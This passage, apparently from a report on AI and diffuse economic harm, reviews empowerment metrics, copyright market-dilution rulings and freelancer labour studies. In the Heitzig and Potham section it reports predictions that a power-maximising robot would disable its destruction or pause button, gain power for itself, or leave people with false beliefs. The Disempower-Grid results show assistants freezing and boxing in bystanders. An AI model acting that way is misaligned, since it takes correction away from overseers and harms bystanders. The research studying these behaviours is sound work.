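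Even a basic register would be hard to maintain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026, explains that no authority can issue identities to every AI agent on the open internet, so an agent that breaks an agreement can come back under another name. The framework's controls are strongest where one organisation governs every agent, as in a warehouse.

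The framework also recognises that some harms come from many reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor to hold responsible. It leaves that problem to lawyers and regulators, and excludes the diffuse effects of AI on society from its scope. Where capable agents use their wealth to become even more capable, it suggests that taxes, caps or reallocation might help if someone can track the resource. It describes correcting prices as a broader collective action problem.

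## Assistants that cost bystanders their options: measuring the loss directly

In the example market, we assumed someone could measure $V$, the translators' attainable value. Relative reachability and attainable utility can't measure it, because both score the AI's own options. Some researchers now score people's options instead, either to find out how much an assistant reduces the options of the people around its user or to define an AI's whole objective in terms of human options.

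### How much a person's actions matter

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study an AI assistant that works for one user while another person, the bystander, shares the same space. In one example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms. This improves the manager's calendar but makes it harder for colleagues to organise their own work, even though nobody designed the assistant to get in their way.

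They measure the loss with *effective empowerment*, which is how much information a person's actions carry about the state of the world a few steps later:

$$E_i^H(s;\pi_A)=I\big(A^i_{0:H-1};\,S_H \mid S_0=s\big)$$

Here $A^i_{0:H-1}$ is person $i$'s next $H$ actions, $S_H$ is the state that follows them, and $\pi_A$ is the assistant's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions. The symbol $I$ denotes mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

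Suppose a translator has offers from four publishers and picks each equally often. Her choice determines which one she works for, so her effective empowerment is 2 bits. Then an agency takes over and assigns her to one of the four at random, regardless of her preference. She still has a 1/4 chance of working for each, but her effective empowerment has fallen to zero.

A reachability measure can miss this, because all four outcomes are still possible and an AI that ran the lottery could bring about any of them. Yang and colleagues point out that other agents or outside forces may be all that keeps a state accessible. Effective empowerment falls when the person's own actions stop affecting which state occurs.

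The measure has gaps too. Actions carry information only if they vary, so a translator who would always pick the same publisher scores zero, even if she could have chosen many others. The score also doesn't depend on how good the outcomes are. Suppose she does zero, one, two or three jobs a month, each equally often, at a fee of 100. She ends the month with 0, 100, 200 or 300. If competition cuts the fee to 10, she ends it with 0, 10, 20 or 30. There are still four distinct outcomes, so she still scores 2 bits, although her labour has lost 90% of its value. The loss shows up only if the model covers a long enough period to include what she can no longer pay for.

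### When small trade-offs add up

An assistant also affects which situations arise later, so Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole run, with a discount $\gamma$ on later steps. They then compare the assistant's learned policy with a reference policy $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$ in the same surroundings:

$$J_B(\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t E_B^H(S_t;\pi_A)\Big],\qquad D_B=J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

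If $D_B$ is above zero, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. The researchers train the assistant only to benefit the user, and calculate the bystander's loss afterwards.

Their main theorem concerns *local trade-off actions*. Compared with what the reference assistant would do, such an action raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be how much more often the learned assistant takes these actions than the reference assistant would, added up over the run with the same discount. Let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander is worse off overall whenever

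$$\eta\,\delta_B>\epsilon_{\text{out}}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an endless run has the weight of 100 undiscounted steps. Suppose the learned assistant takes trade-off actions at 60% of steps and the reference assistant at 20%, so $\eta$ is 40. If each trade-off action takes at least 0.05 bits from the bystander, the 40 extra actions take at least 2 bits in total. If gains elsewhere are at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits overall. If those gains could reach 3 bits, the theorem doesn't settle whether the bystander loses overall.

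So a large loss can consist entirely of small ones, as in the translation market. The theorem is close to bookkeeping, though, because someone has to know $\eta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ before it applies. The example also assumes that the losses don't overlap. By definition, each action's loss includes its effects on all later steps, so adding up the losses from a run of such actions can count the same future damage several times, much as happens with the inaction baseline. The allowance $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ then has to cover the overlap as well as any real gains.

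### Four hundred small grids

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. In the main experiment, each grid is five squares by five. The user and the bystander each follow a planned route to a goal square, and whenever one arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. Boxes block their way, and the assistant can move boxes.

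The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment without knowing where the user wanted to go, and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability and used an assistant that acts at random as the reference. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
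|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave significantly different results only when the assistant could move any box. The layouts were the same for both, so the difference must come from what the assistants learned to do.

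The effect was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's progress, which freezing removes. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant trained on it has less reason to stop those movements. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage. An empowerment-maximising assistant that could move any box disempowered the bystander less often than one that had to stand beside the box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

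The researchers also watched what happened in the layouts with the highest disempowerment:

- An assistant that could only push boxes shoved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run.
- One that could also pull built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it.
- In another layout the bystander began in a corner behind a box. The assistant left the box there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.
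- An assistant with the power to freeze used it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

The rates, which range from 27% to 96%, count any drop in empowerment, however small, so a rate of 43% doesn't show that an assistant usually harms bystanders. The program that generates layouts also boxes the user in and places the other boxes away from the bystander's path. Helping the user therefore often means moving a box, and in such a small grid the box may well end up in the bystander's way. The 96% rate and the gap beside it are much stronger evidence than the rates near one half.

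The experiments also measured something narrower than the formula does. The published estimation procedure tries each of the bystander's possible first moves equally often, then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random, and records the bystander's position after three steps. This avoids giving a score of zero to someone with fixed habits, but it mainly measures the effect of where the boxes and the assistant have ended up, not how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next moves. In the translator's case, it would detect that publishers were no longer open to her, but could miss an agency that overruled her choice each time.

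### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead of information. They propose that an AI system, which they call the robot, should try to increase the power of all the people it affects. The robot needs a list of goals these people might have and a model of how they would act on each one, but it doesn't need to learn what any of them wants.

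For person $h$ and goal $g$, the *goal-attainment capability* $C_h^g(s)$ is the chance that the person reaches the goal from state $s$, with a discount for delay. It is 1 if the goal is already met, 0 if the person has no chance of reaching it, and in between otherwise. Individual power, in bits, combines these chances across all the goals on the list:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can reliably reach any one of eight goals has $\log_2 8=3$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$ is above 1, so reliable options count for more than gambles, and Heitzig and Potham think 2 is a natural choice. A translator who can choose between two guaranteed contracts has 1 bit. If she can choose only between two lotteries, each offering two equally likely contracts, she has at best a 1/2 chance of getting any particular one of the four contracts. With an exponent of 2, the squared chances add up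 to $4\times(1/2)^2=1$, which gives 0 bits.

This measure can register the fall in fees that effective empowerment missed. If one of the translator's possible goals is to pay 250 in rent, she can reach it with three jobs at 100 but not with three at 10.

The robot then adds up everyone's power with a formula that gives more weight to people who have little:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

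The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula's form from a list of requirements. For example, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total, and some losses must be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. Another formula combines $P$ over time and across uncertain futures, and penalises swings and risks.

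### A buyer and a worker

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version of the proposal, with $\xi$ set to 1. Each person then contributes $1/X_h$ to the sum, where $X_h=2^{I_h}$ is their effective number of options, and a smaller sum means more aggregate power.

Suppose a book buyer and a translator each have eight options. The sum is $1/8+1/8=1/4$, so $P$ is 2 bits. An AI translation service then gives the buyer more options and takes some of the translator's. The table shows how many options the buyer needs to keep $P$ at 2 bits.

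| Options the translator has left | Options the buyer needs |
|---|---|
| 7 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 4 or fewer | no number is enough |

With four options, the translator alone contributes 1/4, which already equals the whole original sum. How much the buyer must gain to offset her loss also depends on how many options the buyer already has. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, when both have many options, the buyer must gain at least two for each one she loses if they started with the same number, or at least five if the buyer started with twice as many.

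The formula also gives later losses more weight. Going from eight options to seven adds 1/56 to the sum, while going from two to one adds 1/2, which is 28 times as much. A penalty based on this formula could therefore stop a service's later jobs without blocking its early ones, unlike a penalty based on relative reachability.

The protection is strong between two people but weakens quickly as the number of buyers grows. Suppose the service cuts the translator's options from eight to one, which adds 7/8 to the sum. Each buyer whose options rise from eight to nine subtracts 1/72. The effects cancel exactly with 63 such buyers, so for a popular novel, which has far more readers than that, the service would score as a net benefit.

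Heitzig and Potham give a general limit. If $k\le 2^{\xi}-1$, gains to $k$ people who started with two options can't outweigh reducing another person from two options to one. With $\xi=1$, this guarantees protection against the gains of only one other person, and the gains of two buyers who each went from two options to five would outweigh the loss. Protecting someone's last choice against the gains of a million buyers would take a $\xi$ of about 20.

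At that setting, though, the formula's result depends almost entirely on whoever has the fewest options. If someone has only two options, giving that person about a ten-millionth of an option more would outweigh cutting a translator's options from eight to four. The formula would strongly protect the translator only once she was among the worst-off people in the model. No single value of $\xi$ protects both people who are already poor and professionals who are losing their options.

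### Rivals, prices and models of people

Both measures reflect a translator's loss more closely than the earlier ones do, but they have some of the same problems when applied to a market.

Disempower-Grid uses another baseline, a random assistant, which can give odd results. A random assistant sometimes moves the box away from the corner by accident, so an assistant that leaves the box alone can count as having harmed the bystander. Measured against an inaction baseline, the same assistant would show no effect. It is also hard to picture a random translation service. One that quoted prices at random would still win some jobs, so comparing the real service with it would understate what the real service took.

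Each experiment and formula also covers only one AI system, so neither measure captures the loss in the market with ten interchangeable services. If a random service replaced one of the ten, $D_B$ would still be zero. If one of the ten were Heitzig and Potham's robot and it turned down a job, the translator's power would not increase.

Nobody buys or sells anything in the grids, and an assistant blocks a path directly rather than through other people's choices. Heitzig and Potham come nearest to a market with a small model of money. In it, a different agent controls each of the world's many features and sets it by tossing a coin unless someone pays one unit for a particular choice. A person who wants five features set a certain way has a 1/4 chance of getting all five with three units and a 1/8 chance with two, so a fall in income reduces power. But the price is fixed, so nobody can undercut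 anyone, and the model leaves out what the paid agents gain.

The measures also depend on how the designer models people. The people in Disempower-Grid follow fixed planning rules and never adapt to an assistant that keeps getting in their way. Heitzig and Potham's robot relies on a model of how people pursue their goals, and that model may include habits, mistakes and social norms. If it assumes that translators retrain easily, the robot will calculate that many goals are still within their reach. A company that sells translations would have an obvious reason to prefer that assumption. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" based on convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour.

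The list of goals can also bias the result. If reading each newly translated novel is a separate goal, a thousand cheap translations give a reader a thousand new goals, while the translator loses only one, making a living from translation. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list can divide some kinds of goals more finely than others. They suggest instead treating every state in the robot's model as a possible goal. That removes the separate list, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

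### Would it stop ordinary competition?

A penalty on $D_B$ alone could easily do so because, like any penalty on one group's losses, it leaves out what the other side gains.

Yang and colleagues tried a softer remedy, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Overall it significantly increased the bystander's reward and reduced the user's. In one layout they describe in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having help. The objective weighted the two people equally,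 and the researchers see no obvious way to decide whom to favour.

Heitzig and Potham's robot has no profit to maximise, so it would not compete in the usual sense. It would accept or refuse a translation job according to the effect on everyone's power. It would probably accept if thousands of readers gained a little, and refuse if there were one buyer and the translator had almost no other options. The same reasoning would allow a new bakery with plenty of customers to open. Ordinary competition would survive wherever its gains were spread widely enough, as determined by the robot's calculation. But a company that wanted to earn money would have little reason to run the robot.

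Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to follow instructions, ask for confirmation before irreversible steps, bind itself to promises that people can plan around, and respect social norms that help people reach their goals. It would generally split money equally between two people, and would concentrate it on one of them only if each extra unit bought that person much more power than the last.

They also list less welcome behaviour. The robot might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, or leave people with false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them reach their goals. It might also shift power from some people to others, as welfare maximisation can. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure whether to call these behaviours undesirable, because the robot would do them only when they raised its measure of human power. A translator who lost her work because power shifted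 to someone else would probably call that undesirable.

These are mostly predictions from toy models. In an experiment in the 2025 version, a robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a person's way in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go. But the grid held only one person, so the experiment couldn't test the formula for weighing people against each other.

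In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the robot usually keeps a pause button working unless people would lose too much of their power while it was paused. It usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would then lose its help permanently. Suppose an AI translation service has driven most human translators out of the trade. Publishers now have few alternatives, so they would lose more power during a pause than they would have at the start. By this reasoning, the more people the service replaced, the more reason it would have to disable its pause button.

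Heitzig and Potham suggest a change that could help with this. The designer can make the system assume that it might break down at any time, so that it avoids making people too dependent on it. A translation service built this way would have some reason to keep human translators in business as a backup for its customers. The strength of that reason would depend on how likely the designer makes the system assume a breakdown is.

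The forum post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests trying formal notions of empowerment as measurements, but cautions that they aren't necessarily suitable for an AI agent to optimise. Heitzig and Potham share some of this worry. Because the formula will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, they want the robot to maximise only "softly", favouring actions with high scores without always taking the highest.

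Heitzig and Potham also describe using the formula as a limit: a company's AI could pursue another objective, provided that each action kept expected long-run aggregate power at or above its current level. This would suit a commercial seller much better, since it could still earn a profit. But if people are losing options for reasons unrelated to the service, every action might fail the test, including doing nothing, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that constraints of this kind may be impossible to meet. Even when the limit can be met, it applies only to the total, so the service could still take a translator's last client if enough readers gained.

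## AI-made books and images: the market dilution argument in copyright law

Suppose an AI company copies thousands of romance novels without asking the authors and trains a model on them. The model never reproduces a page from them, but people use it to write thousands of new romances, which they sell cheaply or give away. The new books infringe nobody's copyright, because copyright protects an author's words and not a genre or a style. But readers buy fewer of the old books, a loss lawyers call *market dilution*. The medallion owners had no claim for a similar devaluation, but the novelists may have one because the company copied their books to train the model.

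### When copying is fair

In the United States, it is generally illegal to copy a protected work without permission. The main exception is *fair use*, and a company that relies on it has to prove that it applies. Judge Vince Chhabria set out the law in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judges weigh four factors:

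1. The purpose of the copying, and above all whether it is *transformative*, meaning that it serves a new purpose.
2. The kind of work copied. Novels get more protection than computer code.
3. How much of the work the defendant copied.
4. The effect on the market for the original work, or on its value.

The US Supreme Court has called the fourth factor the most important. It covers only harm from people buying a substitute, so sales lost to a harsh review don't count. Judges also ask what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became "unrestricted and widespread".

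That question is about joint impact. Each of the ten interchangeable AI sellers had a marginal impact of zero, but an AI developer shouldn't be able to defend itself by pointing out that its rivals copied the same books, because the judge has to consider what would happen if all of them copied.

A developer that loses on fair use can often carry on by paying the copyright owners for a licence.

### Thirteen authors against Meta

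Meta trained its Llama language models on books from *shadow libraries*, websites that offer books for free regardless of copyright. The company had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but gave up after finding the rights scattered among individual authors. It downloaded at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen authors who sued. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

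The authors argued mainly that Llama could reproduce pieces of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected both arguments. Neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. Counting lost licence fees as harm would mean that the owner won the fourth factor in every case, because anyone who copies a work could have paid for a licence instead.

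Chhabria thought the authors had a much better argument, which they had barely made. In a typical case, a judge compares one new work with one old one. A new work that is only loosely similar might take a few sales from the original, which the law can usually ignore. But a language model can generate "literally millions of secondary works" in very little time. Chhabria concluded that this kind of harm, which had never mattered in earlier cases, could now decide a case.

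Lord Bramwell made a similar point in the tea-shipping case, but it applied only where each small injury was a wrong. Under Chhabria's argument, the combined effect of AI-written books counts even if every book is lawful.

He expected some authors to suffer more than others. Agatha Christie's books would keep selling, but a flood of AI-written mysteries could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought news articles and gardening guides were more exposed than novels, because their readers care less about who wrote them.

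Meta and several law professors objected that competition from books that infringe nothing is legitimate and shouldn't count. Chhabria replied that a reader who buys an AI-written romance instead of a human-written one has still substituted one for the other. He also thought the competition wasn't legitimate, because training on the authors' own writing helps the model compete.

Chhabria's choice of baseline limits how much of the loss counts. He compared the actual market with one in which language models exist but haven't learned from copyrighted books, rather than one with no language models. Suppose human authors earn 100 a year from romance novels before AI and 50 after. If models trained only on books out of copyright would have reduced their income to 60, the harm from copying is 10. The other 40 is also a real loss, but it doesn't count because it would have happened without the copying.

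The authors offered no evidence of even that smaller harm. Their complaint hadn't mentioned dilution, and one of their experts only briefly discussed reports of AI-written books "flooding Amazon". Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with these authors' books, how many sales they took, and how much of the damage came from the copying. Meta's expert had found no visible effect on the authors' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3, and Chhabria ruled for Meta.

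Those questions are hard for an individual author to answer. Under the legal test, courts consider the combined effect of widespread copying, but each plaintiff still has to connect that combined effect to one company's model and her own books.

Chhabria expected authors with better evidence to win often. But his remarks on dilution weren't needed to decide the case, which the authors lost, so other judges are free to disagree.

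### Teaching children to write

Another judge of the same court, William Alsup, had disagreed two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Authors had sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. Alsup compared the training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which could also produce "an explosion of competing works". In his view, copyright law isn't concerned with this kind of displacement. According to *Federal Judge Delivers Victory For AI Innovation*, an article from the newsletter aicentral that welcomed the ruling, he also thought it would be "unthinkable" to charge people each time they drew on a book they had read.

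Chhabria called the analogy "inapt". He wrote that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* (Alsup, 23 June 2025) | *Kadrey v. Meta* (Chhabria, 25 June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
| Does competition from non-infringing works count as harm? | No | Yes, and it will often decide the case |
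| What about the pirated copies? | Keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use | Fair use, because Meta downloaded them for training |
| Who won on training? | Anthropic | Meta, because the authors had no evidence of dilution |

Alsup's analogy works well for a single book, since a novel by a former pupil and a novel by a model can take the same sale from the same author, and neither infringes. But it doesn't work well for total lost sales, because a class of thirty children might include one future novelist, who will need years to write each book.

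Anthropic still had to pay for the pirated copies. It settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026). *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work before fees and costs. The settlement doesn't cover what the models produce, so an author whose sales had collapsed got money for the pirated copy but not for the lost sales.

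### The law up to November 2026

The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, had published an early version of its report on AI training on 9 May 2025. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. According to The Rio Times's summary, non-commercial research is likely to be fair if the model doesn't reproduce the works, while copying pirated works to make competing content is unlikely to be. The Office saw licensing deals emerging in some sectors and thought it too early for the government to intervene. It says the final version will reach substantially the same conclusions.

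The Justice Department has since taken a position much closer to Alsup's. On 1 September 2026 it filed a statement in *In re OpenAI*, a group of lawsuits by news publishers and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the department wants courts to judge training separately from the model's later output, and to treat training on copyrighted text as highly transformative. It warned that compulsory licensing could slow American AI development and leave the market to the few companies able to afford the licences.

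Judging training separately from outputs would remove most of the dilution argument. A judge who looked only at training would find no dilution, because all the competition for sales comes from what people later do with the model. The outputs, judged on their own, usually don't infringe copyright.

OpenAI asked the court on 4 September to rule that training on news articles is fair use. By 5 November 2026 the judge had not ruled.

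The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against an AI developer in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* on 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write *headnotes*, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. ROSS, a start-up, used 2,243 headnotes without permission to train a rival search tool. The tool answered legal questions with passages from court opinions and never showed users a headnote.

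The National Law Review reports that the Third Circuit found this use "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS was building a replacement for Westlaw. ROSS could have copied the court opinions, which are free to use, but it chose the headnotes because they were easier to work with. The court found, on the fourth factor, that the copying threatened Westlaw's market and took over a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

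The ruling gives some support for counting competition from non-infringing outputs, because the court counted the threat to Westlaw even though ROSS's users saw only public court opinions. But one search tool built to replace one service is very different from large numbers of AI-generated novels. In footnote 7 of its opinion, the court also distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, acknowledging the Justice Department's concerns but saying they didn't apply because the tool couldn't generate original expression.

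The two courts also treat lost licence fees differently. The trial judge in the ROSS case held that harm to a potential market for training data "is enough", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), and the Third Circuit also counted this harm. Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees where the use is transformative. The National Law Review describes the question as open for generative AI.

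In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using the work of the Indian news agency ANI while their case continues. The judge saw no economic harm to ANI because the two companies operate in different sectors, according to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*. This reasoning can miss dilution, because a model's users may compete with a news agency even if the model's developer does not.

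In some newer American lawsuits, publishers say that AI summaries replace visits to their websites. Most of these publishers claim that the summaries themselves copy their work, so they don't need to rely on the dilution argument (Diab 2026, *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*).

### What happened when a marketplace let AI in

The best evidence that dilution occurs comes from stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license for adverts and articles. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large marketplace that announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI-made images if their makers labelled them. The marketplace kept these images out of searches for brands such as Starbucks, mainly because of copyright concerns, so brand searches could serve as a comparison group. Goldberg and Lam treated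 each of 1,841 search terms, 395 of them for brands, as a separate market. They measured how much more the markets open to AI images changed than the closed ones.

The table shows the latest estimates, from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026). The quality score is based on each image's features.

| Estimated effect of letting AI in | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
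| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality score | +10% | +2% |

Buyers got more and better pictures, while artists who worked without AI lost more than a quarter of their sales. The platform charges the same price for every image, so the devaluation appeared as lost sales, not lower prices. Some of the 29% may have switched to AI instead of leaving. The size of the overall gain is less certain than its direction, since Goldberg and Lam put the rise in total sales at 39% in the earlier version.

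Goldberg and Lam also found that AI took over some niche markets almost completely. Human artists fared somewhat better in markets for pictures of people, where the platform requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears. Goldberg and Lam think this requirement makes such pictures harder to produce with AI.

A second study, Kim, Jin and Lee's *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026), covers Pixiv, a Japanese site where people post anime-style art. It examines what happened after the AI image generator NovelAI launched in October 2022. A month later, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of comics, because the software struggled to draw the same character consistently from panel to panel. The study therefore uses comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators, and counts only artists who didn't use AI.

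Illustrators posted 10.1% fewer works as a result of the launch, and those who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions, posted 14.3% fewer. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often, which matters because artists turn attention into subscriptions and commissions. Posts and bookmarks both fell more for illustrators whose main subject, such as Pokémon, had attracted more AI images. This is good evidence that competition caused at least part of the fall, rather than artists' general dislike of AI alone.

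*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024), an earlier study of the art site DeviantArt, found that digital artists published 21% fewer works after the site added an image generator. This drop is harder to interpret because the site also began using members' art as training data by default, and some artists may have held work back to avoid that.

Evidence on artists' incomes is less alarming so far. Winsome Marketing's *Generative AI Hasn't Hurt Artists' Earnings — Yet* reports on an analysis of US wage data from 2017 to 2024, which found no measurable fall in pay for artists in occupations more exposed to generative AI.

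None of these studies fully answers Chhabria's questions. They compare markets with many AI-made images to markets with few or none, while he asked for a comparison with AI trained only on works out of copyright. If such a generator would have reduced the stock artists' sales by 20% instead of 28%, only the difference of 8 percentage points would count as harm from copying. Nobody has estimated the actual difference.

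The results may not carry over to novels either. Chhabria expected more harm to the market for images than to the market for fiction. The need for consistency partly protected comics on Pixiv, and novels need consistency too, but the Pixiv result reflects the software of 2022.

### What the claim depends on

In Hohfeld's terms, authors have a right that others not copy their books, and fair use is a privilege to copy them anyway. Dilution matters because a judge can consider the total loss when deciding whether the privilege applies. Publishing the AI-written novels breaches no duty, however many there are. If the developer hadn't copied anything protected, it wouldn't need the privilege, and the judge would have no reason to add up the losses.

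If ROSS had trained its tool on the free court opinions and won the same customers, Westlaw would have lost just as much business but would have had no claim.

The same goes for books. Suppose one developer trains a model on copied novels, and another trains an equally good model on licensed novels and books out of copyright. Authors lose as many sales to the second model as to the first, but they can sue only the first developer. The second model also weakens that suit, because it is evidence that the market would have shrunk even without unlawful copying. Chhabria thought in 2025 that a model limited to books out of copyright would probably perform much worse. If that gap closes, authors will still lose just as many sales, but none of the loss will count as harm under his baseline.

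The claim also depends on what the person who loses work owns. A translator whose published translations were in the training data might be able to argue dilution if she kept the copyright. A colleague who sold his copyright to a publisher couldn't, even if he lost the same clients to the same software. A cab driver couldn't either, because he has no copyrighted work for a developer to copy.

A ruling for authors would leave ordinary competition alone, since a novelist who reads her rivals and then outsells them hasn't copied their books. It would also require a particular company to buy licences or train on something else. Chhabria expects that developers would pay and publishers would start licensing books in bulk.

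But licence fees might cover very little of the loss. Suppose each of 1,000 authors loses $2,000 a year to AI-written books, and the model would be just as good without any one author's work. A developer offers each of them $100 for a licence. An author who refuses still loses the $2,000, because the model can learn from the other 999, so she is better off accepting. If they all accept, the developer pays $100,000 in total, while the authors lose $2 million a year. Authors who bargained as a group could ask for much more, because the developer couldn't easily train the model if they all refused.

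*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes a new test for infringement with a similar weakness. Under this test, an AI-made work infringes on an existing one if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. This could protect an artist with a unique style from imitation, but it would do little for romance novelists, because a model trained on thousands of similar books could probably generate the same new novel even if any one of them had been left out.

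*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) instead proposes shifting regulation away from training data and copyright, and taxing the volume of AI output. Its argument rests on a model and a simulation, not on real market data. Such a tax could apply equally to models trained on copied books and on licensed ones. But a flat charge per work would tax an AI-written book that readers love as much as one that nobody reads.

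## Freelancers and young workers: what has been measured

Any response to the total loss, such as a tax on AI output, needs an estimate of its size. Most people own nothing like a copyright, so no court will assess their losses from AI, and the evidence has to come from economists. Economists have mostly studied freelancers, whose clients can stop hiring them at any time, and people in their early twenties, who are looking for a first job. Both groups have lost work, but economists disagree about how much of the loss AI caused, and nobody has traced any of it to a particular AI system.

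### Freelancers

Ramp's *AI's First Substitution* gives two reasons why freelancers would feel the effects first. A company can cut freelancers by letting their contracts run out, without paying severance. Companies also tend to hire them for single tasks, such as writing a blog post or designing a logo, and language models do many of these tasks well.

The earliest studies covered the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, a large marketplace for remote work, and compared those in occupations more exposed to generative AI with those in less exposed ones. The more exposed freelancers got 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. Hui said that top performers had the largest setbacks, as INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports.

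Demirci and colleagues counted job posts instead, and *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) summarises their results. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that AI can automate had fallen 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators arrived.

Estimates like these come from *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change in the exposed group with the change in another group over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a recession. The 21% is a fall relative to manual-intensive posts, so the number of writing and coding posts did not necessarily fall by that much. If manual-intensive posts had risen from 100 to 120 while writing and coding posts fell from 100 to 95, the estimate would still be about 21%.

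The method can also understate a loss. Suppose earnings in exposed work fall by 20%, and the displaced writers then bid for other jobs and push earnings there down by 5%. The comparison gives a gap of about 16% and omits the losses of people who were already doing those other jobs. There are signs of this kind of spillover. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that the number of jobs in exposed parts of the market fell faster than the number of freelancers, so each remaining job drew more bids. Some freelancers moved into programming-heavy work, where demand was falling by a similar amount.

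More recent figures are larger but harder to interpret. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used spending records from his employer Ramp, which handles companies' expenses. The share of business spending going to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to AI model providers rose from zero to nearly 3%. According to Ramp, more than half of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 have stopped entirely.

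Part of this fall may have nothing to do with AI. The measurement starts a year before ChatGPT's release, and some businesses that left the marketplaces may have hired their freelancers directly. Spending on AI also grew by more than five times what the marketplaces lost, so most of that increase probably paid for other things.

In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared what people do with ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a stake in the answer. They divided freelance work into 63 categories and looked at how each category's share of Upwork posts changed between early 2023 and late 2025. In 43 categories, the share fell where people used ChatGPT heavily for that work or rose where they didn't, which is consistent with ChatGPT replacing freelancers. The other 20 showed the opposite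 pattern.

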